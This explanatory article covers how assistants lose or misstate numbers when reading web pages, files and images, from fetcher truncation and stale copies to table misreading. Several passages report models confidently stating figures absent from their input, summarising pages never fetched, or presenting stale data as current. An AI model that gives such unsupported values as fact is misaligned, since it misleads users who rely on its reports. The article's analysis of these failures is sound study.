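# Why language models give wrong numbers when asked to read a web page or data file

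## What happens when a model is asked for a number from a document

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on enormous collections of writing and use them to build assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask the assistants for figures from a particular place, such as the price on a product page, a total in a spreadsheet or the balance in a bank's database. The answer is often right, but sometimes the assistant confidently gives an exact figure that appears nowhere in the document, or one that appears there but means something else. These errors are hard to notice because a wrong number looks much like a right one, and the person asking doesn't already know the answer.

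The cause of a wrong number depends on what was in the model's context when it wrote the number.

Models read and write in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, produces one more, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. It produces the numbers in its answer the same way it produces the words.

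The model can take the number from what it memorised during training. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for ordinary users, calls this parametric memory and describes it as a side effect of learning to predict text. It works well for facts that many pages repeat, such as the boiling point of water, but badly for a figure that appeared once on a single page, and it cannot include a measurement someone took this morning.

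The figure can also come from the context, which is everything the model can read when it answers. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to a working memory, separate from the text the model trained on. It includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, any files the user attached, and usually hidden instructions from the company behind the assistant. Anthropic gives a limit of a million tokens for its current flagship models, roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but the context contains only what a person or a piece of software has put into it.

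### An address is not a page

Pasting a web address into a chat adds the address to the model's context. The address is a few dozen tokens that give the name of a site and perhaps a date and some words from a headline. Software has to fetch the page itself, and a language model cannot do that on its own. The model can still continue the text, and the words in the address are often enough for it to predict what the page would probably contain.

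*ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), shows how convincing the result can be. In March 2023, when ChatGPT had no connection to the web, Willison made up four addresses in the style of the technology site Ars Technica and asked for a summary of each. None of the addresses led to a page. Two had absurd headlines (the singer Taylor Swift is secretly a panda; Swift discovers a new breed of panda), and ChatGPT rejected both as fictional. The other two shared a plausible headline, about Swift arguing for science education, and differed only in the year. When the year was 2023, ChatGPT's reply placed the article in the future. When it was 2021, ChatGPT returned a full summary that included a tweet, a science teachers' conference and Swift's earlier support for the 2017 March for Science.

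The refusals made the illusion stronger, because an assistant that turns down fake articles appears to have checked them. Even Willison, who had used ChatGPT since its launch, admits to a moment of doubt after the first two.

Other people saw the same behaviour when they asked for data. In one example Willison cites, a user asked ChatGPT to list the processors on a Microsoft page whose address indicated that it covered Intel processors supported by Windows 11. ChatGPT produced a list, and some of its entries may well have been correct, because many other pages name those processors and the model could have memorised them. This case is more misleading than the Swift article because most people would take a partly correct list as good evidence that the assistant had read the page.

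GPT-4, which was new at the time, did better but was inconsistent. It replied that it could not access live websites when asked for the processors. When asked about the invented 2021 article, it described an opinion piece that Swift had written for Ars Technica, whereas the older model had described a tweet. Willison found no pattern in when it refused and when it invented an answer. ChatGPT later became able to browse the web, and Willison marked his own article as out of date in August 2024.

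### The gauge at Mill Bridge

Assistants reach the web, files and databases through tool calls. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the developer tells the model which tools exist. To use one, the model outputs a structured request instead of an ordinary reply, naming the tool and the details it needs. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then uses that result to write its answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model outputs a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. The developer's application runs the tool and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees, which the model uses to write its reply. The model receives only what the software returns, which Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) call the payload in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*.

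Suppose a water authority runs a web page for a gauge on the River Hallow at Mill Bridge. In a browser, the page shows a current level of 3.42 m, a flood warning level of 3.80 m and a record level of 5.17 m. The warning and record levels are in the page's text. The current level changes every fifteen minutes, so the page arrives with an empty slot for it, and a script (a small program that the browser runs) then fetches the latest reading and fills the slot.

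A user pastes the address into an assistant and asks what the river level is right now. The model outputs a tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "web_fetch",
  "input": { "url": "address of the Mill Bridge page" }
}
```

The fetching software downloads the page, does not run the script, and returns this payload:

```json
{
  "type": "web_fetch_result",
  "title": "River Hallow at Mill Bridge",
  "data": "Current level: -- m. Loading latest reading. Flood warning level: 3.80 m. Highest level on record: 5.17 m."
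}
```

The model then writes its answer: the River Hallow at Mill Bridge currently stands at 2.87 m.

Nothing in the payload supports 2.87. The figure is still plausible because it is in metres, has two decimals, and is below the flood warning level, as river levels are on most days. Training on many gauge pages allows a model to produce a plausible reading but gives it no information about the actual one.

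The names in the two blocks follow Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for the page fetcher that developers can give to Claude. The missing value is also consistent with that documentation, because the tool does not support pages built by scripts. If the server had been down, the tool would have returned an error code, making it clear to the model that the read had failed. Sethi and colleagues call that a signalled failure. The failure at Mill Bridge is unsignalled because the payload arrives as a successful result, and only the two dashes show that the value the user wanted is missing.

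A model can say so when a page comes back without the requested content. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a developer's test in which a long tutorial page came back as little more than a title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu. Claude correctly reported that the tutorial's content was missing because it needed a script to appear. At Mill Bridge, the equivalent honest failure would be to give no number and explain that the page came back without a current reading because the level loads by script.

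A model may also fail to call a tool it has. By default, the model's output determines whether a call happens, so an assistant with web access can still answer from the page's address alone, as ChatGPT did in 2023. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) tested several models on tasks that needed tools and traced all of the fabricated outcomes to seven replies in which the model had made no tool call.

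The models in OpenAI's *Web search* guide can search, open a page and look for text within it, and Anthropic and Google offer similar tools. The main difficulty now is that a read can fail or return only part of the page. OpenAI's safety testing reflects this change. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model in September, includes a test named "Broken Search Tool" in its chapter on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

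### Five different wrong numbers

An empty slot is one way a model can get a river level wrong. The five ways described below all involve the same invented gauge, where the true reading is 3.42 m.

| Error | What the context held | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | "Current level: -- m" | 2.87 m |
| Damaged content passed on | "Current level: 342 m", with the decimal point lost on the way | 342 m |
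| Misread neighbour | The correct 3.42 m, next to the flood warning level of 3.80 m | 3.80 m |
| Outdated value | Yesterday's copy of the page, with a level of 2.95 m | 2.95 m |
| Wrong calculation | The correct 3.42 m and 3.80 m, and a question about how far the river is below the warning level | 0.48 m (correct: 0.38 m) |

An invented value has no source in the context. Willison's *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”* describes a small experiment from May 2025 that isolates this error. Willison made a PDF with one white page and one black page, turned the pages into images and asked GPT-4.1 mini to describe them. The model described a stylised red maple leaf and the silhouette of a sitting cat. Given the same images, the full-size GPT-4.1 reported a white page and a black page.

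Sethi and colleagues use the term "relay" for passing on damaged content. In their example, a user asks for an account balance, the tool returns the characters "#Zx!!" with a status of "ok", and the model replies that the current balance is #Zx!!. Nobody would act on that reply, or believe a 3.42 m reading that lost its decimal point and became 342 m, which is taller than the Eiffel Tower. Damage is worse when it leaves a believable figure, such as 3.2 m if the 4 is lost instead. Relay also includes treating missing data as zero, so answering "0 m" when the page shows two dashes would count.

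Sethi and colleagues group invention and relay together as fabrication, meaning that the model states as fact a value the payload cannot support. With an instruction typical of commercial use, they found it in about one in seven replies after a failed read. The grouping makes sense for judging the answer, since in both cases the model had no usable value and gave one anyway. Separating the two helps someone trying to repair the system, because relay leaves a trace in the payload that software can look for, while an invented value such as 2.87 does not.

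When a model misreads a neighbour, the payload contains the right value but the model reports another. This error is easy to confuse with fabrication. If the model had answered 3.80 m to the original payload, which had dashes instead of a reading, the user would have seen the same wrong figure. But that would have been fabrication, because there was no correct reading to overlook and the model would have filled an empty slot with a nearby number. Telling the two errors apart requires checking the payload, because the answer can be the same in both cases.

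A model may give a number that was once correct but is now outdated, because page fetchers often keep stored copies to save time. Anthropic warns that its tool may not return the latest version of a page. Gemini's page reader looks first in Google's index of the web and visits the live page only if the index has no copy, according to *URL context*, Google's guide for cloud customers. Google's Firebase guide for app developers, also titled *URL context*, lists freshness among the tool's limitations. An old copy is fine for looking up the year a museum opened, but it can give the wrong level for a river that has risen 47 centimetres overnight.

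If the model can't tell that a copy is old, the fault lies with the tool. But sometimes the model is warned and still presents old data as current. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* records four instances of this, in which a live check of a database had failed and the tool supplied an older, stored status marked as stale.

A wrong calculation needs no fault in the reading at all. The model has both levels, copies both correctly, and subtracts badly.

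Anthropic tells its users that when a model gets something wrong, the cause is usually missing, incorrect or low-quality context. This rule of thumb is about right for the invented, damaged and outdated levels. It does not explain the errors where the model read a neighbouring value or subtracted incorrectly, because nothing was wrong with the context.

People commonly call all five "hallucination". Mike Caulfield, known for a method of checking claims online, has called the term "nearly worthless" for this reason, in a passage that Willison quotes. He argues that the word first referred to things a model makes up out of nothing, and that people then stretched it to cover any error or imperfect summary.

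In December 2024, Willison came across a Google AI search summary that described a nonexistent sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* and gave its release date as 25 August 2024. The date came from a fan website for imaginary sequels, which Google's system had retrieved and given to the model to summarise. Willison called this a hallucination, but readers objected that the model had correctly summarised the text it received. He agreed that it was not a classic case, but kept the word for the system as a whole because it was making false statements about the world.

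That seems a fair conclusion about *Encanto*, but it shows how little the word "hallucination" helps anyone who has to fix an error. The release date does not belong among the five errors at Mill Bridge, because the model's answer matched its source, and the source was fiction. A team that called the 2.95 m reading a hallucination might look for a better model when it needed a newer copy of the page.

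## How a page or file becomes text, and where the number is lost

Several programs process the Mill Bridge page before the model receives any of it, and each one can drop the river level, with or without an error message.

### Search results and stored copies

If the user asks about the river without giving an address, the assistant has to search first. According to Anthropic, the search tool in Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, returns only the titles and addresses of the results, so Claude needs a second tool call to read any of the pages. A title like "River Hallow at Mill Bridge, live level" doesn't include the level itself, so a model that answers before opening the page can only guess.

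OpenAI's search tool gives the model content from the pages it finds, and the developer can set how much. OpenAI recommends the lowest of three settings for lookups that need only a few details. That seems to include a question about one river level, but a smaller extract is more likely to leave out a figure from the middle of a page. Search content can take up at most 128,000 tokens, even when the model has room for more.

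The model may be given a stored copy of the page. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a step-by-step inspection for developers, reports that Claude Code reuses a fetched page for 15 minutes, long enough for the gauge to publish a new reading. Google's stored copies can be even older. Soon after Google released its page reader, DEJAN, a search marketing firm, changed the title of a test page and found that Gemini still returned the old one. There was no trace of a visit from Gemini, so it had probably read Google's stored copy.

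Anthropic's fetch result includes the time at which the tool retrieved the content, which may help the answering model spot an old copy. Google's sample response gives each address a status of "success" but no date. Developers can now tell Anthropic's fetcher to ignore stored copies, according to *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide. Stored copies remain the default because live fetching is slower, and Anthropic advises bypassing them only when the user explicitly wants fresh content or the source changes quickly. A river gauge changes quickly enough to qualify, but the developer of a general assistant would have to anticipate such cases.

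### Blocked and incomplete pages

Some sites use a file called robots.txt to bar automated visitors, and Anthropic's fetcher returns an error code when that file excludes it. The fetcher also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. Links to filtered tables can exceed that limit because they often contain the station, the dates and the units. Google's reader does not open paywalled pages or Google Sheets, and it can fail on formats it does support. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, one valid public PDF produced an error in every run.

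These failures are signalled, and a later section covers what models do with them. The people running the system can still miss them. When a fetch fails, Anthropic reports the overall request as successful and puts the error code inside the reply, so a monitoring program that checks only the request's status will record no problem.

A value that a script loads goes missing without any error, as at Mill Bridge. A tool that opens the page in a real browser can run the script and collect the reading.

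### Conversion and truncation

A web page arrives as HTML, a format in which tags mark the headings, links, tables and menus. The software that fetches the page usually strips most of the tags and produces plain text or Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. A person viewing the page can match a number to its label by position, colour or a box around both, but the converted text often leaves only the order of the words to connect them.

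A page's menus tend to survive conversion and come first in the text. Agent Ecosystem Testing measured the text that Anthropic's fetcher returned for two documentation pages. On the short page, 81% of the text came before the first heading, and on the long page, 97.5% did.

That becomes a problem when the tool shortens the page. Developers can limit the amount of text, and Anthropic's fetcher cuts off anything over the limit. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page 25,000, so a limit of 5,000 leaves ample room for the average page but removes four-fifths of the large one. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a test with that limit. The menu filled all the available space, and the text broke off in the middle of a link before the article began.

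Some tools insert a marker when they cut text short. The page fetcher in Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, does this when it cuts a page at 50,000 characters. Without a marker, the model has to infer from an abrupt ending that text is missing. Claude did so in the 5,000-token test, when the developer asked it to describe what it had received.

Claude was much worse at estimating length. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* records that Claude estimated one page at 13,700 characters in one run and 14,200 in another, while a script counted 25,925. Asking an assistant whether it received the whole page can therefore reveal an obvious break, but it doesn't measure how much text arrived.

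### When a smaller model reads the page

In Claude Code, the model that answers the user usually doesn't see the page. A tool fetches the page, converts it to Markdown, trims it if it is long, and sends it with Claude's question to Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model. Claude receives Haiku's answer. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* described this process in October 2025, and Anthropic's current reference describes much the same one for most pages. Anthropic warns that Claude's reply can omit anything on the page that Claude did not ask about.

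The extra model can also hide the fact that a number was lost. At Mill Bridge, only Haiku would receive the two dashes. If Haiku replies that the page gives no current level, Claude can report that. If Haiku gives 2.87 m as the current level, Claude receives no sign that the reading was missing. Claude can then copy the number exactly, and checking its answer against its payload will reveal no error. Someone would have to compare Haiku's answer with the page to find it.

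Zyte, a web scraping company, uses this design to explain why an assistant can miss a price. It quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's reference, which called the tool "lossy by design", and argues that neither a bigger model nor a more careful prompt can recover information the model never received. The argument is correct, though Zyte has a commercial interest in people wanting a different fetcher.

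With newer versions of Anthropic's own fetcher, developers can shorten a page by having Claude write a small program that picks out the relevant parts before they enter the context. The program copies digits exactly, but if it searches for "Current level" on a page that uses the words "Latest stage", it will find nothing. Developers can also leave the fetched page out of the response they get back, but then the response contains no copy to compare with the answer.

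### A patent that did not exist

In *Conversion problems in AI web search*, Nils Durner traced a false statement to the conversion step. Durner develops a chat program called MyChatty and tested it with the question "Who is Nils Durner?". The model Kimi K3 incorrectly replied that Durner held a patent on bootstrapping peer-to-peer networks, which means helping computers find and join a network that has no central server.

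The error began with Durner's profile on ORCID, a public register of researchers' work. It lists a withdrawn patent application and an academic paper as separate entries. The search tool from OpenRouter, a model-access service, compressed the page and merged the two entries. In the resulting text, the title of the paper on peer-to-peer networks appeared above the patent application number, followed by the names of a conference and the European Patent Office. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, made a similar mistake and cited the patent number. An OpenAI model did not use the ORCID page and made no claim about a patent.

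Durner does not call this a hallucination, because the models had received "damaged evidence" and turned it into grammatical prose. In the terms used for Mill Bridge, they relayed damaged content. The damage was harder to spot because the patent number was real and appeared on the page.

Durner also found that DeepSeek gave a 2025 award a date from 2024 after MyChatty's own page reader had separated the dates of several awards from their names. When Durner replaced the converter with one that kept each organisation, date and award together, DeepSeek reported the dates correctly. The page had not changed, so this is fairly good evidence that the conversion caused the error.

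With text from a better converter, DeepSeek distinguished the paper from the application but still described the withdrawn application as a patent. Durner's tests cover one person's profile and a few replies, so they show how conversion can produce a false answer but not how often it does.

### Numeric answers with and without web access

Despite these losses, a model that can search should do better on obscure figures than one that relies on memory. Yan's *Why Search-Enabled LLMs Still Get Numbers Wrong* tested this in a pilot study with four models and 300 questions, such as the birth rate in Angola in 2020. The questions covered 20 indicators for each of 15 countries.

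| Model | Accurate without search | Accurate with search | Extra correct answers per 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.67% | 44.00% | 37 |
| Gemini | 35.00% | 44.67% | 29 |
| Qwen | 19.67% | 36.33% | 50 |
| Claude | no figure given | lower than without search | below zero |

Search helped three of the four models, but each of the three still got more than half of the answers wrong. Yan lists several reasons. A model may find data for the wrong year or a source that defines the indicator differently. It may also cite a page that does not support its answer, or combine several weak hints into one figure that it states confidently.

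The pilot is too limited to settle much. It is one person's unfinished project, and Yan still plans to check a subset of the answers by hand and test the citations more strictly. The reported total of 1,200 evaluated examples allows only one answer per model and question, but the comparison requires two, so Yan may have counted each pair as one example. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. Yan also does not report how many errors of each type there were, so it is unclear how many of the wrong figures came from pages that did not arrive intact.

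### How much of a file the model receives

A service can accept a file without the model reading all of it. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives an upload limit of 2 million tokens for a text document and about 50 MB for a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, puts only the first 110,000 tokens of a document straight into the context and the rest into a search index. For a document at the upload limit, the model would start with about a twentieth of the text.

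When developers send spreadsheets or CSV files (plain-text tables with commas between the values) through OpenAI's programming interface, the system reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, according to OpenAI's *File inputs*. The model receives those rows, some information about the headers, and a summary produced by another model call. It does not receive charts or images from the spreadsheet.

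Previews can be much smaller. mistral.rs, a program for running models on one's own computer, provides a preview of 4,096 characters for a text or CSV file, according to *OpenAI-compatible file inputs* in its guide. For a spreadsheet or PDF, the model at first receives only metadata (details about the file). It can get more if it has tools for opening files.

Claude Code marks its limits more clearly than most tools. If a text file exceeds 25,000 tokens, Claude gets the first part with a "PARTIAL view" notice that states how much it received and how to read the rest. If the file exceeds 256 KB, an ordinary attempt to read it whole returns an error. The file reader also rejects Excel workbooks and lists other ways to open them. The limit is less obvious when a user attaches a workbook by typing its name after an @ sign. Claude then receives the file's location but none of its contents. A name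 such as "revenue_by_region_2026.xlsx" hints at what the file contains, as the invented web addresses did for ChatGPT in 2023.

### Spreadsheets and PDFs as plain text

A spreadsheet loses part of its structure when software turns it into text. A cell with a formula normally stores both the formula and its last result, and a converter may pass on either. If another program generated the file and nobody has opened it in a spreadsheet application, there may be no stored result, and the model receives "=SUM(B2:B97)" or an empty cell. When a heading such as "March" is merged across three columns, the file stores it only in the first, so the other two columns lose their month. A converter that reads every sheet, including hidden ones, can also put an abandoned draft budget next to the current one without marking which one is current.

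OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to avoid several unrelated tables on one sheet, empty rows or columns that split the data, and images that contain values. Some converters treat an empty row as the end of a table, so the rows below it lose their column headings.

PDFs are harder because many of them contain no table in the ordinary sense. The file stores characters and their positions on the page, and the extraction software has to work out the rows and columns. Suppose the water authority publishes this table, in which the gauge at Old Weir is out of order:

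```
Station       Current   Warning   Record
Mill Bridge   3.42      3.80      5.17
Old Weir                2.90      4.05
```

A simple extractor writes each row as a line and drops the extra spaces:

```
Station Current Warning Record
Mill Bridge 3.42 3.80 5.17
Old Weir 2.90 4.05
```

Every digit is correct, but 2.90 is now the first number after "Old Weir", where the current level should be, so the most natural reading of the line gives 2.90 m as the current level. A model could detect that the row is one number short, but the text doesn't show which number is missing.

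A scanned PDF is a picture of a page and may contain no characters, in which case a plain text extractor returns nothing. Character recognition software can recover the text, but it may drop a decimal point or read a 3 as an 8. How a file is processed can also depend on where the user puts it. ChatGPT Enterprise processes the page images as well as the text of a PDF attached to a message, but only the text of a PDF stored with a project.

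Many systems split a long document into chunks, search for the ones that best match the question, and give the model only those. This works for a question such as which gauge stands at Mill Bridge, because one chunk contains the answer. It works badly for a total, which needs every row, or for a maximum, because the chunk with the highest number may not be among the best matches. Splitting can also separate rows from their headings unless the software repeats the headings in each chunk.

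A failed file search can also look like a search that found nothing. Older versions of Claude Code's text search returned "No files found" when the search program rejected the request as invalid, even if the text was there. Claude would have had good reason to conclude that the data did not exist. Anthropic has since changed the tool to return an error.

### 200 rows out of 10,000

Suppose the water authority also offers a CSV file for Mill Bridge. It has 10,000 rows, one for every 15 minutes from 1 January to mid-April, and each row contains the river level and rainfall. A user uploads the file and asks for the total rainfall and the highest level. The software gives the model the first 200 rows, which cover 50 hours. That is realistic, since the 4,096-character preview in mistral.rs would hold about 156 rows of this file.

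The first two days of January were dry, and the river flooded on 9 March.

| Question | All 10,000 rows | First 200 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Total rainfall | 260 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Highest level | 4.66 m | 2.31 m |
| Readings above the flood warning level | 212 | 0 |

A model that adds up the visible rows correctly gets 1.6 mm, less than 1% of the true total. If it is also given the file's row count, 10,000, it might multiply by 50 and get 80 mm, which is much more believable but still less than a third of the true total. Scaling up works only if the visible rows are typical of the whole file, and the first rows of a file in date order are usually not typical.

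A model can't estimate a file's maximum by scaling up the maximum of the part it reads. The highest value in that part may equal the highest value in the whole file or fall short of it. Even 200 rows chosen at random would include the highest reading only one time in fifty. With the 1,000 rows that OpenAI's programming interface reads, the model would see only about the first ten days of readings, which end two months before the flood.

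Unlike the 2.87 m at Mill Bridge, none of these answers is invented. The 2.31 m is in the file, and it is the highest number in the part the model received. The answer is false if the model presents it as the maximum for the whole period, and the model can avoid that only if it has information that the file continues.

Running code on the file avoids the row limit. The model writes a short program, other software runs it on all 10,000 rows, and the model receives only the result, in this case 4.66. OpenAI recommends this method for spreadsheet tasks that involve totals or custom calculations. The program can still be wrong, since the model may write it after seeing only a few rows. If the gauge records 99.99 whenever its sensor fails, a program that takes the maximum will return 99.99. And if the program prints the whole table instead of calculating the answer, the output can exceed the limit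 for tool results. Claude Code then saves the output to a file and gives Claude a preview, so Claude again sees only part of the table.

Users often don't know how their file was processed. ChatGPT Enterprise usually runs code on spreadsheets but extracts text from Word documents, so the same table can be handled differently in each format. In the forum thread *XLSX not uploading to vectorstore/Assistant API files*, one participant suggests exporting a table and uploading it with a .txt extension. Another reports that the answers were poor and that the model did not seem to recognize the table's structure.

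User reports of invented file contents are hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Gemini ignored constraints, injected external data, and failed to read file uploads*, a user uploaded a CSV file of American consumer goods companies and asked Gemini for a shortlist, with strict instructions to use only that file. The shortlist included stock symbols, such as MO and GIS, for companies not in the file. The user concluded that Gemini had ignored the instructions and used outside data.

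That may be right, but the same user also reports that Excel files repeatedly failed to convert, sometimes leaving the data unreadable. If the table never reached the model, it could have named well-known companies from memory based on the topic alone. The post is an anecdote with no record of what was sent to Gemini, so it cannot show whether Gemini ignored the table or never received it.

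## How a model writes a number: copying, misreading and guessing

Once the tools have returned what they could of the page or file, the model writes its answer one token at a time. It writes 3.42 as a 3, then a decimal point, then the remaining digits. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

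### Digits as tokens

Models differ in how they divide a number into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, Alibaba's Qwen and early versions of Meta's Llama use one token per digit, while newer versions of Llama and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows that the number 100 is one token for Llama 3 but three for Qwen and Google's Gemma.

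Claude seems to use groups of three as well. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test that lengthened a number one digit at a time, up to forty digits, and recorded the total from Anthropic's token counter at each length. The total rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on. That fits groups of three starting from the left, although the counter gives only totals and doesn't show where each token begins.

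| Number | One token per digit | Groups of up to three, from the left |
|---|---|---|
| 3.42 | 3 / . / 4 / 2 | 3 / . / 42 |
| 342 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 342 |
| 3420 | 3 / 4 / 2 / 0 | 342 / 0 |
| 1234567 | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 / 6 / 7 | 123 / 456 / 7 |

People group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567, so that each group has a fixed meaning (millions, thousands, units). When a model groups from the left, the token "342" can be the whole of 342 or the start of 3420, depending on the next token, which the model has not written yet. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites experiments in which arithmetic was more accurate with digits grouped from the right than from the left.

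Copying should be affected less, because a model that finds the token "342" on a page only has to write the same token again. Copying is harder when the answer uses a different format. If a page gives a figure as 1,234,567 and the answer leaves out the commas, the digits are grouped as 1, 234 and 567 on the page but as 123, 456 and 7 in the answer, so the model has to regroup them as well as copy them.

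### How a model copies from its context

Copying depends on attention, the part of a model's design that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. Before writing a token, the model gives every earlier token in the context a weight and takes in more information from those with higher weights. It does this many times in parallel, and different components weight the tokens by different criteria.

Suppose the Mill Bridge page had arrived with "Current level: 3.42 m" in it. After writing "currently stands at", the model can match those words to "Current level" and give most of the weight to the tokens that follow it on the page, which makes 3 by far the most likely next token. Once the model has written the 3, it can find the same digit on the page and continue with what comes after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, describes a simple version of this second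 step, in which attention components look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely.

Because of this, a model can copy a number that it never saw in training. It can also copy the wrong number if the match leads to the wrong place. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to double the last term of a list that ended in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26. The model began by writing that the last term was 1.81. With a list that ended in 7.43, 8.51, 1.05, it picked 1.05. Over many such lists, the model did better when the digit it had to write was a 1 or 2 than when it was an 8 or 9. The size of the digit would make no difference if copying depended only on the list, so it seems that when the match is weak, what the model has learned about numbers in general also affects what it writes.

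### The right digits with the wrong meaning

A number in a document has meaning only with its labels. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal for checking figures automatically, stores each value with an indicator, an entity, a time and a unit. For the gauge, these would be the current level, Mill Bridge, the time of the reading and metres. A model can copy a value exactly and still be wrong because one of these four labels belongs to a different figure. It may give the level at Old Weir instead of Mill Bridge, the record level instead of the current one, or last year's figure instead of this year's. It may also copy "412" from a table of flows and miss a heading that gives the unit as thousands of litres.

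Tables make these errors easy because their rows and columns look so alike. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the errors happen. They gave models tables with questions or related tasks and looked for replies that cited a cell incorrectly, for instance by taking an organisation's name from one column when the question was about the award in another. They also looked for replies that left out something the task needed, such as a single date in a list that should have covered every row. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the replies using the correct answers, and when the researchers inspected its judgements, about 93% were right.

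On a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of replies with at least one such fault. Model size here is the number of adjustable values in the model, in billions (B).

| Model | Replies with a table-reading fault |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 46.5% |

Llama 4 Scout did worse than the smallest Qwen3 model, although it is larger. The type of table also mattered. Qwen3 8B's rate rose to 33.6% on questions about company financial reports. The table's format made less difference, with rates between 14% and 18% for the three formats Yang and colleagues tried. Telling the model to use only the table and make sure every value matched it exactly lowered the rate slightly, from 14.0% to 12.5%.

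These percentages count faults anywhere in a reply, including in the reasoning before the answer, so they are not rates of wrong answers. Nearly half of Qwen3 8B's faulty replies still ended with the correct answer. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained no table-reading fault, so something else had gone wrong, such as the calculation. The faults also include some invented table content, which would count as fabrication in this account. The tested models are small compared with those behind the main commercial assistants, so the last two rows of the table are a poor guide to those assistants' rates, which could be higher or lower.

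Yang and colleagues then tested whether a critic, a second model that looks for these faults, could make the answers more accurate. Whenever the critic found a fault in part of a reply, the first model rewrote that part, with a limit of eight tries. With a critic that had been given the correct answers, which a real system would not have, the largest gain was 11.96 percentage points, from 54.8% to 66.7% correct for one model. The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter critic that works without the answers. It added at most 6.89 points, for the same model on the same questions. For Qwen3 8B, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, it added at most 1.1 points.

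The first model often read the table correctly on a later try, even though the model itself had not changed. This suggests that it was able to read the table and had slipped. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues reduced errors by making the model pay more attention to the whole table just before it cited a value, but they did not test this on a larger scale. They also noticed that a model often repeats its first mistake for the rest of the reply. A likely reason is that a wrong number in the model's own reasoning becomes part of the context it copies from, and is usually closer and more clearly worded than the cell in the table.

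A long document gives the model more chances to match the wrong entry. The full Mill Bridge file has 96 rows for each day, and neighbouring rows differ by only a few characters. If someone asks for the level at 14:15 on 9 March, the rows for 14:30 that day and 14:15 the day before are both very close matches. *MMTU* (2025), a large collection of table tasks, lists long tables among the typical causes of error, along with misaligned rows and columns and merged cells. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less accurate when given four extra documents per question. The models also gave more answers that matched neither the relevant document nor their earlier answers from memory. Both models are now old, so the result is better evidence that extra text can reduce accuracy than of how much it does so in current models.

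### Numbers in charts, maps and screenshots

Some numbers reach the model as part of an image, so it has to recognise the digits and work out from their position what they refer to. Current models are much better at recognising the digits.

Models still make mistakes with images, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find simple. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason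 helped much less on visual perception than on text.

Each question was kept only if at least one model had failed it, so the questions don't show how often errors occur in normal use. Mugs and neon signs also differ from charts, but a model that sometimes matches a colour to the wrong letter could presumably also match a line in a chart to the wrong legend entry.

Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu (2026), in *TerraArt*, tested this kind of matching directly with contour plots, where each line joins points of equal value. They marked a point A inside several rings and printed values on only the inner ring and the next one out. The model had to decide whether the value at A was higher or lower than most of its surroundings. On a map of heights, an inner ring at 900 m and an outer ring at 890 m would put A on a hill. If the values were swapped, A would be in a hollow.

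Each printed value stayed on its own line. The researchers changed only its position along that line, so that the label closest to A sometimes belonged to the inner ring and sometimes to the outer one.

| Model | Correct when the nearest label is on the inner ring | Correct when the nearest label is on the outer ring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
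| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right about 50% of the time. GPT-6 Luna's 21% is far below that, which means it was consistently treating the nearest number as the value of the inner ring. Two of the researchers took a blind test with the same kinds of question and got 107 of 108 right.

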